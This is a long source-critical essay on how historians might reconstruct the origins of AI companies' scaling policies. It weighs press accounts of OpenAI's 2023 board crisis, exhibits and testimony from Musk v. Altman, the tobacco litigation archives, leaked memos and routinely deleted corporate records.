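All three major accounts draw on many interviews. Hagey's extract uses dozens, according to Al-Sibai. The full biography uses more than 250, according to PrometheusRoot's *The Optimist*, a book-listing page, but it covers Altman's entire life. Hao interviewed about 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune (2025), and Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people. So many interviews make the accounts more reliable on the company's general atmosphere, which dozens of people experienced,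 but help much less in establishing what the directors said to one another. Four directors voted for the dismissal, and only a few other people knew it was coming, so a reporter with 250 interviews may have the same two or three witnesses to that discussion as a reporter with 90.

The wording of an attribution helps show what kind of witness a reporter had. Hao attributes a remark by Sutskever about building a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence to "a researcher who was present", and says two others confirmed that he often mentioned such a bunker. She attributes his loss of faith in Altman to people "familiar with his thinking", who might have heard it from him or inferred it. Retellings tend to lose these distinctions. Fortune credited the bunker remark to "people present at the time", although the extract from Hao's book has only one person who clearly heard it. The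 full book may name more.

Sutskever's deposition provides a rare check on Hagey's reporting. He said he hadn't spoken to her for her article, so her knowledge of his thinking must have come from other people or from documents. A lawyer read him two of her sentences. He agreed that he had been waiting for the board's make-up to allow Altman's removal, but disagreed that he had expected employees to cheer, saying he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. Hagey's source evidently knew him well but had exaggerated a little, or guessed. Two sentences are a small sample, and the lawyer chose them, but they suggest that Hagey is more reliable on what people did than on what they felt.

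Farrow and Marantz had the best access to documents, and the New Yorker employs fact-checkers. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses their 16,000-word article. A fact-checker can confirm that a memo contains an accusation and that a source stands by a quotation, but often nobody outside the company can check whether the accusation is true. Publishers of non-fiction usually leave fact-checking to the author, so books are checked less consistently. Hao has acknowledged an error in *Empire of AI*, in a comparison involving a data centre's water use, but it has no bearing on the board.

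### What the reports can support

The most useful material for a historian of scaling policies is about the Deployment Safety Board, the closest thing OpenAI had to a scaling policy before the framework. Hagey reported three incidents, and for each the summaries identify either a different witness or none.

| Reported incident | Probable source | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4; only one had approval | Toner, who found out | The safety board's approvals |
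| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval | One or more directors, unnamed in summaries | Microsoft's release records |
| Altman told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need review; the head lawyer denied saying so | Murati, through Sutskever's memo | The head lawyer's messages |

Retellings of the India incident differ. In TBPN Digest's version, Altman failed to tell the directors about the test, whereas in thezvi's he allowed Microsoft to launch it. Allowing the launch would be a decision to break the rules rather than a failure to report, so a researcher should check Hagey's wording before using either version. Sutskever included the GPT-4 Turbo allegation in his memo but has since admitted under oath that he knew of it only second-hand.

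Together, the reports make it likely that by autumn 2023 some of OpenAI's leaders considered the safety board's approval a real requirement, since they thought evading it was serious enough to report to the directors. The reports also suggest that the process depended partly on the chief executive's word about what had been approved. Both would have been good reasons to write a more formal policy. Nobody has shown that they were OpenAI's reasons, and these leaders might have wanted a policy anyway because Anthropic had one or the British government had asked for one.

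The former directors may not be able to help. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, Altman didn't tell the board about ChatGPT before its release. If so, the directors may also have heard little about a policy that staff were still drafting. Aleksander Madry, who led the Preparedness team when OpenAI announced it, and anyone who commented on drafts in November would be better people to ask.

The crisis came too late to influence Anthropic's RSP, which the company had published 59 days before the dismissal. Dario Amodei's notes are from his years at OpenAI, which ended in 2020, and the published coverage presents them as complaints about Altman. They may help explain why he left, but not why he wanted capability thresholds in late 2022. Sutskever also recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, on the weekend after the dismissal, about merging the two companies and having Anthropic's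 leaders run both, but the talks ended almost immediately. In the deposition, a lawyer for OpenAI asked him about the connections between Toner and Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky, and Karnofsky and the Amodeis. Those connections are real, but a lawyer's questions aren't evidence that Anthropic had anything to do with the dismissal, and Sutskever said he had heard only speculation about whether Anthropic had contacted directors.

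The reports are even less useful on Google DeepMind. Its staff had published the argument for such a policy in May 2023, and the company adopted its framework six months after Altman's return. None of the main witnesses to the crisis worked there at the time, so they had no better view of its decisions than other outsiders.

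## Using court records from Musk v. Altman

The lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* could compel disclosure through discovery, whereas reporters who covered OpenAI's board crisis had to rely on people who were willing to talk. Elon Musk filed the lawsuit in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not parties, so the case was likely to provide evidence about the origins of only one scaling policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

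### From private message to public exhibit

A company's private message has to get through several stages before the public can read it.

1. *Request.* One side asks the other for documents on particular subjects. To get documents from someone outside the lawsuit, it sends a subpoena, a legal order to produce them. If nobody asks about a subject, nobody has to hand over anything on it.
2. *Production.* The lawyers who receive the request collect files from the people most likely to have something relevant, usually search them by date and keyword, and stamp a number on each page they hand over.
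3. *Privilege.* The same lawyers hold back confidential communications in which someone asked for or gave legal advice. They list these in a log, and the other side can challenge the entries.
4. *Selection.* Each side chooses the documents that help its case.
5. *Admission.* The judge decides which of those documents the jury may see.
6. *Sealing.* The judge can also keep all or part of a document from the public, for example to protect a trade secret.

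A draft of the Preparedness Framework could have been left out of the court record at any of these stages. Musk's lawyers might never have asked for it, OpenAI might have claimed privilege over a lawyer's comments on it, or Musk's lawyers might have read it and decided it wouldn't help them win.

Researchers can use the page stamps on the trial exhibits to estimate roughly how much the public hasn't seen and to work out whose files a document came from. MTS, a daily livestreamed news show, has published the exhibits as a dataset that includes some of the stamps. OpenAI's announcement of Altman's dismissal is stamped OPENAI_MUSK00039061 and 39062. If the numbering began at one, OpenAI handed over at least 39,000 pages. The stamp on a Slack message in which Toner announced a new interim chief executive begins SUTSKEVER_MUSKSUB, which suggests that Musk's lawyers got the message from Sutskever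 by subpoena.

In *Pretrial Order No. 1* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave Musk and the OpenAI defendants 24 hours each to present their cases, including opening and closing arguments, and gave Microsoft eight. The lawyers could use only the exhibits they had listed in advance. With so little time to cover a decade, neither side would have spent an hour on who drafted a safety policy unless the answer helped its case.

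The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) shows that she also excluded some of the material a historian would most want. She excluded a Wall Street Journal article of 28 March 2025 about Altman's removal, almost certainly the extract from Hagey's book, as hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. She also excluded the parts of McCauley's deposition answers that quoted or responded to the article. The judge excluded a series of posts from May 2024 as well, in which a former OpenAI executive, probably Jan Leike, explained why he had left.

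The judge also limited testimony about the law firm WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's witnesses could tell the jury that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation. Musk had complained that OpenAI was disclosing privileged material selectively, and the judge didn't want the trial sidetracked by a dispute over how the firm had worked. Someone who read only the exhibits would therefore not learn what WilmerHale had concluded.

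These rulings do not mean that the excluded material is false. The hearsay rule keeps jurors from relying on statements by people who cannot be cross-examined in front of them. A historian has more time than a jury and can compare a press report with other sources, so has no reason to apply the court's rule.

Some evidence enters the court record by accident. During Musk's cross-examination, his lawyers failed to object to a document about his $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reported that this opened the way to much more evidence about the bid.

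### Where to read the record

Gonzalez Rogers ordered the lawyers to make each day's admitted exhibits public by 3 p.m. MTS links to the resulting PDFs and adds its own transcriptions and commentary. It warns that the text may contain scanning errors and that its commentary is a "best-effort interpretation", so researchers should quote from the PDFs.

The motions and orders are on PACER, the federal courts' paid online service, under case number 4:24-cv-04722. They are worth searching as well as the exhibits, because lawyers often attach deposition excerpts to motions. For example, OpenAI attached parts of McCauley's and Toner's depositions to its motion about news articles.

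The court reporter sells trial transcripts, and federal courts normally put them on PACER 90 days after the reporter files them. The jury watched video testimony from Murati, Toner and McCauley. The judge excused the reporter from transcribing long recordings played in court but told the lawyers to supply a text, which should be attached to that day's transcript. The court streamed live audio from 4 May but prohibited recording it, according to its notice *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026).

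News reports of the trial sometimes conflict. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman was "creating chaos". Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she said this about Musk. Bloomberg probably made a mistake, because the other coverage supports Khaleej Times' version and Musk had left OpenAI's board years before the events she was describing.

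Two particularly useful articles are The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), which lists and describes the exhibits, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Copies of both circulate on unrelated websites, so researchers should look for the originals on the publishers' sites. This is especially important for the list, because The Verge was still adding to it. The version that runs to 1 May 2026 ends several days before the witnesses on safety appeared.

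### What the exhibits are about

That version describes 83 exhibits, and 60 of them date from 2015 to 2018.

| Date of the document | Exhibits | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | Musk's charitable account |
| 2015 | 8 | Founding and governance |
| 2016 | 17 | Donations, the office lease, computing power |
| 2017 | 21 | Control of OpenAI and plans for a for-profit company |
| 2018 | 14 | Musk's departure from the board, new funding |
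| 2019–2020 | 9 | The for-profit arm, Microsoft's investment |
| 2022 | 2 | OpenAI's valuation |
| 2023 | 2 | Musk's questions about OpenAI's structure |
| 2024–2026 | 4 | Musk's bid for OpenAI, other messages |
| Several years, or undated | 5 | Donation records, agreed facts |

The count includes some documents more than once. Altman's June 2015 proposal for an AI lab appears under two exhibit numbers, and so does an August 2018 email about investment terms. About a third of the list is donation records, tax returns and papers about the office building.

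The documents' dates reflect what the two sides were arguing about. Musk had to show what the founders had promised while he was giving them money. OpenAI wanted to show that he had known about its plans for a for-profit company and had waited too long to sue. Documents from 2015 to 2018 served both purposes, because Musk was closely involved then. He had no part in running OpenAI in 2023, so a memo from that year about testing models would have been little evidence of what he knew.

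None of the 83 descriptions mentions the Preparedness Framework, and a web search for the framework and the name of the case turns up no exhibit. No document on the list dates from between June 2023 and November 2024, the period when the framework was announced and published. Later exhibits include some from the autumn of 2023. MTS has Murati's texts with Microsoft's chief executive from the days after Altman's dismissal and the letter in which employees demanded that the directors resign, but these are about who would run the company.

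The descriptions only summarize the exhibits, so this search could have missed a passing mention of the framework in an exhibit on another subject. A researcher with MTS's full dataset could search every transcription for "preparedness", "deployment safety" and the name of Aleksander Madry, who led the Preparedness team. Finding nothing would show only that neither side had put such a document in front of the jury.

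In October 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk to suggest that they form a "Safety Board", which he called the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. In an email the next month, he wrote that the bylaws would require the directors' consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

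The contemporaneous emails show that OpenAI's founders were discussing a check on dangerous releases seven years before ChatGPT. This partly supports the insider account, although neither email, as The Verge describes it, includes tests, capability thresholds or a promise to stop training. Altman was also trying to persuade Musk to commit $100 million, and Musk was worried enough to call AI potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat". Altman had good reason to offer him a safety board, whether or not he thought OpenAI needed one. The list contains no evidence that the founders set up the board.

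### Testimony about the Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint review committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Witnesses talked about both, so a complaint that "the board" didn't know something can refer to either.

| Matter | Body that should have known | Witnesses | Reported defence response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft released GPT-4 in India before a safety review | Deployment Safety Board | Campbell | None on the release itself |
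| Altman misreported whether a new model needed review | Deployment Safety Board | Murati | None on the statement itself |
| OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the directors | Board of directors | Toner, McCauley, Zilis | None on the lack of notice |

Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and joined the team that prepared for artificial general intelligence. She testified on 7 May that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch reports that she was concerned that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents" and to know that people were reliably following its safety processes, though she didn't consider the model a great danger.

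Hagey had already reported this incident, so Campbell's contribution was to confirm it under oath and by name. She may not have seen it happen. The news reports leave out how she knew and mention no testimony from her about Altman's part in it. Her evidence therefore doesn't resolve whether he allowed the release or only failed to tell the directors about it, and retellings of Hagey's account differ on this point.

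In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company. This comparison had nothing to do with India. They also asked her about money and computing power, and the reports of her answer differ but are compatible. According to TechCrunch, she acknowledged that building artificial general intelligence would probably take significant funding. The Mendocino Voice (2026), which carried a Bay City News report, reported that she said commercial products needed the computing power but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

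**Altman's statement to Murati.** Murati testified that Altman falsely told her the legal department thought a new model didn't need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* summarises the testimony without naming the model. The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, because Hagey reported the same complaint about it and Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a similar allegation about it at the trial.

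Sutskever's memo contained the same complaint second-hand. Murati's deposition is better evidence because she was testifying under oath about her own conversation, but it doesn't add an independent source.

Murati's testimony also can't establish what Altman believed. He might have lied or misunderstood a lawyer's answer, and Murati would have heard the same thing either way. The lawyer's testimony or a message from that week would help distinguish the two. Murati has since co-founded an AI company, so she now competes with Altman. But she also testified that she had wanted him to return in 2023 and that the directors hadn't followed "a process that could be trusted". Someone who only wanted to damage him would probably have left that out.

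Molo put the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was answering a hypothetical question about facts that Molo hoped to prove, so his answer is not evidence that the conduct took place. Readers of a short news report could easily miss that the question was hypothetical.

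Toner, a former OpenAI director, gave the only reported testimony about how well the reviews worked. She said there was no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). If she is right, OpenAI was improving its reviews before it had a scaling policy. But the only evidence for this is a few words in a live blog. The transcript may show which years she meant and how she knew.

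Her other testimony was about the board of directors. She learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, then a director, said the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but the directors who voted to dismiss Altman agree with her on this point.

McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them. She explained that overseeing the for-profit company was their main job and that they depended on him for information. In the news reports, she doesn't describe how the Deployment Safety Board handled any particular model. Her testimony makes Murati's complaint more plausible because it suggests other people had similar trouble with Altman, but McCauley didn't witness the conversation.

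OpenAI's defence concentrated on Musk's motives. It argued that he was trying to undermine a competitor and had been content with a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's honesty when they cross-examined him. Neither side needed to establish how safety reviews had worked at OpenAI. The judge also warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by questions about AI's dangers, according to ABC News. The lack of a reported answer to Campbell or Murati is therefore only slight evidence that OpenAI had none.

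Preparing for a trial can also change what a witness remembers. Robertson and colleagues report that Zilis's answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition. She said she recalled certain messages because she had reviewed the documents many times since the deposition, and one of OpenAI's lawyers remarked, "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered." Her deposition is probably better evidence of what she remembered before that review.

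### What the testimony adds to the framework's history

The press reports had already made it likely that OpenAI had a working review process before it published the Preparedness Framework, and that some of its leaders took the process seriously. The sworn testimony supports both points. Some of OpenAI's staff already knew how to run such reviews, which helps explain how the company could publish a framework less than two months after announcing one.

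There is much less evidence that the incidents led OpenAI to write the framework. Nobody has reported any testimony that an executive asked for a stricter policy because of India or GPT-4 Turbo. The dates make a link possible, because Altman made his statement to Murati before his dismissal in November 2023 and the framework came out in December. But OpenAI had announced its plan for a policy on 26 October, and the conversation with Murati may have taken place before or after that announcement.

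The framework's text gives a slight reason to doubt the connection. OpenAI promised in it to evaluate its models as often as needed to catch meaningful changes in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. GPT-4 Turbo was a cheaper, updated version of a model that OpenAI already sold, and the Indian release was a partner's decision. A rule about computing power might not have caught either release. A policy written in response to those incidents would probably have started with who decides that a model needs no review and what partners may release. Drafts from the autumn of 2023 might show that the authors considered both.

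The testimony is even less useful for separating the surge from the other possible causes. To separate them, a researcher would need to know why OpenAI's leaders thought the existing process was no longer enough, and the lawyers had no reason to ask about that.

### A verdict about the time limit

The jury found that Musk had sued too late. A plaintiff has a limited time to bring a claim, usually counted from when he knew, or should have known, about the harm. Gonzalez Rogers had decided before the trial that the jury would consider whether Musk had sued in time on each claim. The jury's role was advisory, but on 18 May 2026 she accepted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

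The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether Altman had misled Murati or whether the release in India broke OpenAI's rules. It would be wrong to cite the verdict as clearing OpenAI's safety record or as a sign that the jurors disbelieved Campbell. They could have believed all of her testimony and still reached the same verdict, so the verdict doesn't make it a more or less reliable source.

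Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quoted the judge as saying that the trial depended on "who the jurors are going to believe". The verdict rested on the time limit, so it does not show which witnesses the jurors believed on safety.

The losing side in a federal civil case normally has 30 days from the final judgment to file a notice of appeal, though certain post-trial motions can extend this. The PACER docket will show whether Musk appealed and what came of it. An appeal about the time limit for suing wouldn't itself resolve the disputed safety history, because appeal judges mostly review legal rulings and don't hear witnesses again. But if Musk won a new trial, there could be more testimony, and both sides would know which parts of the first trial had hurt them.

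### What the tobacco archives could show

The best-known example of historians using documents from lawsuits is their work on the tobacco industry. Minnesota and a health insurer sued the cigarette companies in 1994. By the time the case settled in May 1998, the companies had handed over more than 30 million pages. The companies agreed to keep the documents open to the public in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. A wider settlement with 46 states later that year required them to put documents online. The University of California, San Francisco, now runs a searchable archive of more than 14 million documents.

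Historians have used these records to reconstruct how companies came to make a public promise about safety. In January 1954, cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers, promising to put people's health above every other consideration and to support research. The historians Allan Brandt and Robert Proctor describe how company heads met at the Plaza Hotel in New York the month before, after widely reported experiments linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice. The companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which helped plan the statement and the campaign around it.

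Historians of tobacco found planning documents in the companies' own files from the weeks before the statement was published, so they can say who proposed it, who helped write it and why it appeared that winter. The companies' promise turned out to be largely a response to public alarm, but this is no evidence that AI companies acted for the same reason. Similar records could let researchers answer the same questions about scaling policies, but nobody outside OpenAI has them for the Preparedness Framework.

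Even an archive of that size has biases. The public health researchers Ruth Malone and Edith Balbach warned in 2000 that it was incomplete, and that its size and poor indexing made it hard to search well. Lawyers had asked for what they needed to win, so some subjects are much better covered than others. Stacy Carter reviewed research based on the archive in 2005 and found that authors often gave too little detail about how they had searched it. A researcher looking for a cynical memo among millions of documents will probably find one, so readers need to know which search terms the researcher used and how many documents suggested otherwise.

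The tobacco companies had also involved lawyers in scientific research and then claimed that the results were privileged legal communications. In 1998, the Minnesota court ordered them to release about 39,000 such documents, after finding that privilege did not protect communications made to further a fraud. Without that ruling, historians would have a much more flattering record of what the companies knew. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused privilege, but its lawyers probably commented on drafts of the framework, and those comments may well stay private.

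The tobacco lawsuits also produced detailed findings. In the US government's separate case, Judge Gladys Kessler wrote more than 1,600 pages in 2006 setting out her conclusions about the companies' conduct. Historians can see which evidence she accepted and why, even if they disagree with her. The verdict in *Musk v. Altman* contains no comparable findings about OpenAI's safety reviews.

The Minnesota and Musk lawsuits differ most in what the plaintiffs wanted to know. Minnesota's lawyers had to find out what cigarette companies knew about health and why they had told the public something else, which is also what historians wanted to know. Musk's lawyers needed evidence about a nonprofit's promises to a donor, so even the full set of documents OpenAI produced might contain little about the framework. A lawsuit accusing a company of breaking its scaling policy would probably produce much more,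 because the lawyers would have to ask who wrote the policy and what they meant by it.

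## Private records that were leaked, withheld or deleted

Nobody appears to have sued a company yet for breaking its scaling policy. Until someone does, internal documents about how the policies began will reach the public mostly through leaks. A leaked document can be excellent evidence because its author was usually writing for colleagues or investors, not the public. But the leaker chose which document to release and may have released only part of it.

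### Checking a leaked document

1. Establish who published it. A newspaper has lawyers and a reputation to protect, so it has reason to check that a document is real. An anonymous account has much less.
2. Find out whether the company confirmed it. An apology for a memo confirms it as well as a press statement does.
3. See whether the whole text is available. A reporter quotes the most striking lines, and the next paragraph may qualify them.
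4. Work out whom the author was writing for. Investors want to hear about growth, and staff want to hear that the company still has principles.
5. Ask who gained from the leak. An angry employee will pick the most embarrassing page, while a company that is raising money may be quite happy for people to read about its ambitions.

The oldest Anthropic document in circulation is a pitch deck supposedly from 2022, but the dates in the account published with it don't fit together. In February 2026, Dominguez (2026), in *Anthropic's 2022 Pitch Deck Just Leaked*, offered paid newsletter subscribers the ten slides with which Anthropic had supposedly raised $580 million. A genuine 2022 deck could be very valuable, since a slide about stopping at a capability threshold would be nearly conclusive evidence for the insider account. But Dominguez places the deck in late 2022, with the cryptocurrency exchange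 FTX as lead investor, while Anthropic announced that funding in April 2022 and FTX collapsed that November. He also writes that Claude didn't exist yet, while Amodei recalls having a first version shortly before ChatGPT came out. The slides may be real and the inconsistencies due to careless reporting, but researchers shouldn't rely on the slides until somebody shows where they came from.

The pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023 has a better provenance. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarises Anthropic's plans to raise $5 billion over two years, enter a dozen industries and spend a billion dollars on "Claude-next", a model ten times more powerful than those available at the time. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to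 catch. Anthropic doesn't seem to have confirmed the deck, but the next month it announced a funding round of the kind the deck described. The full text isn't public.

Anthropic's fundraising deck became public a month after the company's March essay announced its plan for capability thresholds. A company can consistently plan a much stronger model and set conditions on building it, but the deck shows that these conditions could hurt Anthropic commercially, because it was asking for money to build a model that its own rule might stop. The published extracts fit two readings. Someone who trusts the company will see a promise made against its commercial interest. A sceptic will answer that Anthropic, given these plans, needed some reply to the calls for a pause, and that a conditional promise let it keep scaling in the meantime.

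The missing slides might help to choose between them. If Anthropic warned investors in the spring that it might have to stop training, that would be good evidence that it took the idea seriously, because such a warning could put them off.

Two leaked staff messages by Amodei are more candid but much later. On 20 July 2025 he told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*, quotes him as putting the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more and saying that without it, "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that WIRED obtained the message, and that Amodei admitted in it that the investments would enrich dictators and said he was "not thrilled about it". He was explaining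 the decision to employees who might object, so he had reason to stress how necessary it was. Still, the message is direct evidence that by 2025 he would compromise on a principle to keep up with rivals. This is somewhat relevant to the 2026 rewrite of the RSP, which loosened Anthropic's promises in view of what competitors might do, but it is almost no evidence of what he wanted in 2022.

The second message, from early 2026, is the best authenticated of these leaks, because Amodei apologised for it. He wrote it within hours of OpenAI announcing a deal with the Pentagon. In it he called OpenAI's approach to the deal "safety theater", a phrase that referred to the military contract and not to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, after The Information published the leak, he said the memo did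 not reflect his "careful or considered views". Historians usually prefer the earlier and more private of two statements, but Amodei wrote the memo in anger and apologised while trying to calm a dispute with the government, so neither statement is a reliable record of what he thought.

Companies also leak material accidentally. In spring 2026 Anthropic did so twice, according to The Information (2026), first with a draft post about its Claude Mythos model and then with some of the source code of its coding product. Nobody chose this material to make a point, as can happen with deliberate leaks, but it was all about products.

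None of these documents is directly relevant to how a scaling policy began. Sutskever's memo comes closest, but its complaint about safety reviews is about the process OpenAI had before it had its framework.

### The records that would matter most

| Record | Does it exist? | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts of the RSP | Yes in 2023, by Amodei's account; Anthropic may not have kept them all | When each part entered or left the policy |
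| Messages between Amodei and Christiano from late 2022 | Perhaps; they may have only talked, or the messages may be lost | Whether the idea came before ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's board minutes on adopting the RSP | Almost certainly | Who proposed it, and when |
| ARC Evals' advice to companies | It gave advice; written copies probably exist | Which ideas came from outside, and who else received them |
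| Google DeepMind's internal approvals | Somebody must have approved the framework; there may be no single document | Why adoption took a year, and whether the Seoul summit set the date |

Drafts are the most promising private records. Many collaborative online word processors save each change with its time and author, so an early version may survive even if nobody meant to keep it.

The messages from 2022 would resolve the hardest question, and they might survive because two people would have had copies. Christiano didn't work for Anthropic, so the company's deletion settings would not have covered his own accounts. But a short message such as "good talk yesterday" would show only when a conversation took place, and the evidence for what was said would still be the participants' memories.

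Board minutes probably contain little useful detail, because lawyers often write them to prove that the directors considered a matter properly, and leave out who said what. The papers that executives sent to the directors before the meeting would probably be more informative, since executives had to explain in them why the company should bind itself. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law lets a shareholder with a proper purpose ask to inspect such records, but a shareholder who obtained them would normally have to keep them confidential.

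ARC Evals' files could be more useful than any one company's, because they might show whether Anthropic and Michelle Donelan, the British minister, received versions of the same memo. ARC Evals, now called METR, presumably promised the companies confidentiality, so it may need their permission to release anything.

Donelan's department is the only participant from which outsiders have a legal right to request records. Under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask for its letters to the companies and notes of its meetings with them, but officials may refuse in order to protect commercial secrets or policymaking. Records that the government selects for permanent preservation normally go to the National Archives after 20 years, which would be about 2043 for those on Donelan's request to the companies.

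### Why records disappear

Some people choose to send messages that disappear. A copy of the memo that Sutskever sent by disappearing email survived, but other such messages may not have. Other records exist, but their holders aren't allowed to share them because a lawyer claims privilege or because they signed a confidentiality agreement, as most employees do when they join. Computers delete many other records on a schedule.

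Court cases against Google document several of these practices. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement* reproduces a 2008 memo in which Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, warned staff that "anything you write can become subject to review in legal discovery". He also announced that the company would keep some chats for less time, according to Edelman's *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations*, a critic's collection of the court filings. From that year, Google deleted chats between employees after 24 hours unless somebody turned the history on. ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback'* reports that the deletions continued after an antitrust investigation had obliged the company to preserve evidence.

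In February 2023 the US Department of Justice asked a court to punish Google. Its *Memorandum in Support of the United States’ Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023) alleged that the company had destroyed a whole category of written messages every day for nearly four years. Legal Dive reported that Google called the charge unfounded and said it had produced over 4 million documents in that case alone. According to a journalist quoted by Tsai (2023), the daily deletion stopped on 8 February, shortly before the government filed its motion.

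Two judges then handled this differently. In a case brought by the games company Epic, the court held a hearing with witnesses and found that Google had "willfully failed to preserve" relevant chats, according to a later order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024). Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the government's case about internet search, declined to sanction Google. He ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly, and said he could reach that conclusion without presuming that the deleted chats were unfavourable to the company.

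Mehta nonetheless severely criticized how Google had trained its staff. The company had told them to add a lawyer to emails on sensitive subjects, and its outside lawyers at first withheld as privileged tens of thousands of records that turned out not to be. Google had also advised staff to avoid words such as "dominance" and metaphors from war or sport. Unlike deletion, this kind of advice stops people from writing things down in the first place, so there is no record for an archive to recover.

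These cases concerned search, apps and advertising, and no court has found that Google deleted records about AI safety. DeepMind was a separate company within Google's parent, Alphabet, until April 2023, so its staff may have used different tools or settings. The cases do show that a gap in such a company's files can result from routine deletion. The known period of daily erasure includes the ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when Google's executives were deciding how to respond. Google DeepMind approved its framework more than a year after the erasure ended, so records about it were more likely to survive, although the duty to preserve evidence for an advertising or search case may never have extended to people working on safety.

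Advice to write carefully would also distort the records that survived. A cautious employee would say "we need this out before the summit" or "this model could get people killed" aloud rather than write it down, so the absence of such remarks from a file doesn't show that nobody made them.

### When silence counts as evidence

Mehta had to interpret such a gap. The two sides had exchanged millions of pages and he had admitted over 3,500 exhibits, yet they included none of the openly anticompetitive messages that had turned up in earlier monopoly cases. He attributed this to Google's training of its employees, not to the company's innocence. He could still decide the case because Google's contracts showed what it had done and, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), he did not need to make a finding about intent. A historian who wants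 to know why a company adopted a policy cannot avoid the question of intent.

The political scientists Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, advise researchers to begin with how the people involved decided whether to leave traces of their actions and motives. For scaling policies, this means that a missing record is evidence that an event didn't happen only if, had it happened, somebody would probably have recorded it, somebody would probably have kept the record, and the researcher could probably have obtained it.

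We can have a record of a remark only if someone wrote it down, the record survives and the public has seen it. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so one low figure is enough to ruin an argument from silence. Suppose that an OpenAI executive told colleagues in October 2023 that they needed a policy because Anthropic had one. There might be a 90 per cent chance that someone wrote this down, an 80 per cent chance that the message survives and a 5 per cent chance that the public has seen it. The chance that we have it is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 3.6 per cent. We would expect to find no record 96.4 per cent of the time if the executive had said it, and all of the time if nobody had. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.964, about 1.04, so the lack of a record is almost no evidence that the remark was never made.

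For the claim that Anthropic publicly promised capability thresholds before March 2023, the first figure is 100 per cent, because a public promise is itself a record. If the other two are 90 per cent each, a careful search would have had an 81 per cent chance of finding the promise. Finding nothing therefore gives a likelihood ratio against the claim of 1 divided by 0.19, or a little over five. Silence in the public record is fairly good evidence against a public act but very poor evidence against a private one. The figures in both examples are guesses, but no reasonable guess would reverse the comparison.

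To judge a gap in the records, a researcher needs to know its context. If Anthropic released all of Amodei's messages from late 2022, and they included long discussions of safety with many people but nothing about limits on scaling, that absence would be considerable evidence against his recollection. It would be weaker evidence if a whole month of messages was missing or if he and Christiano usually spoke by phone.

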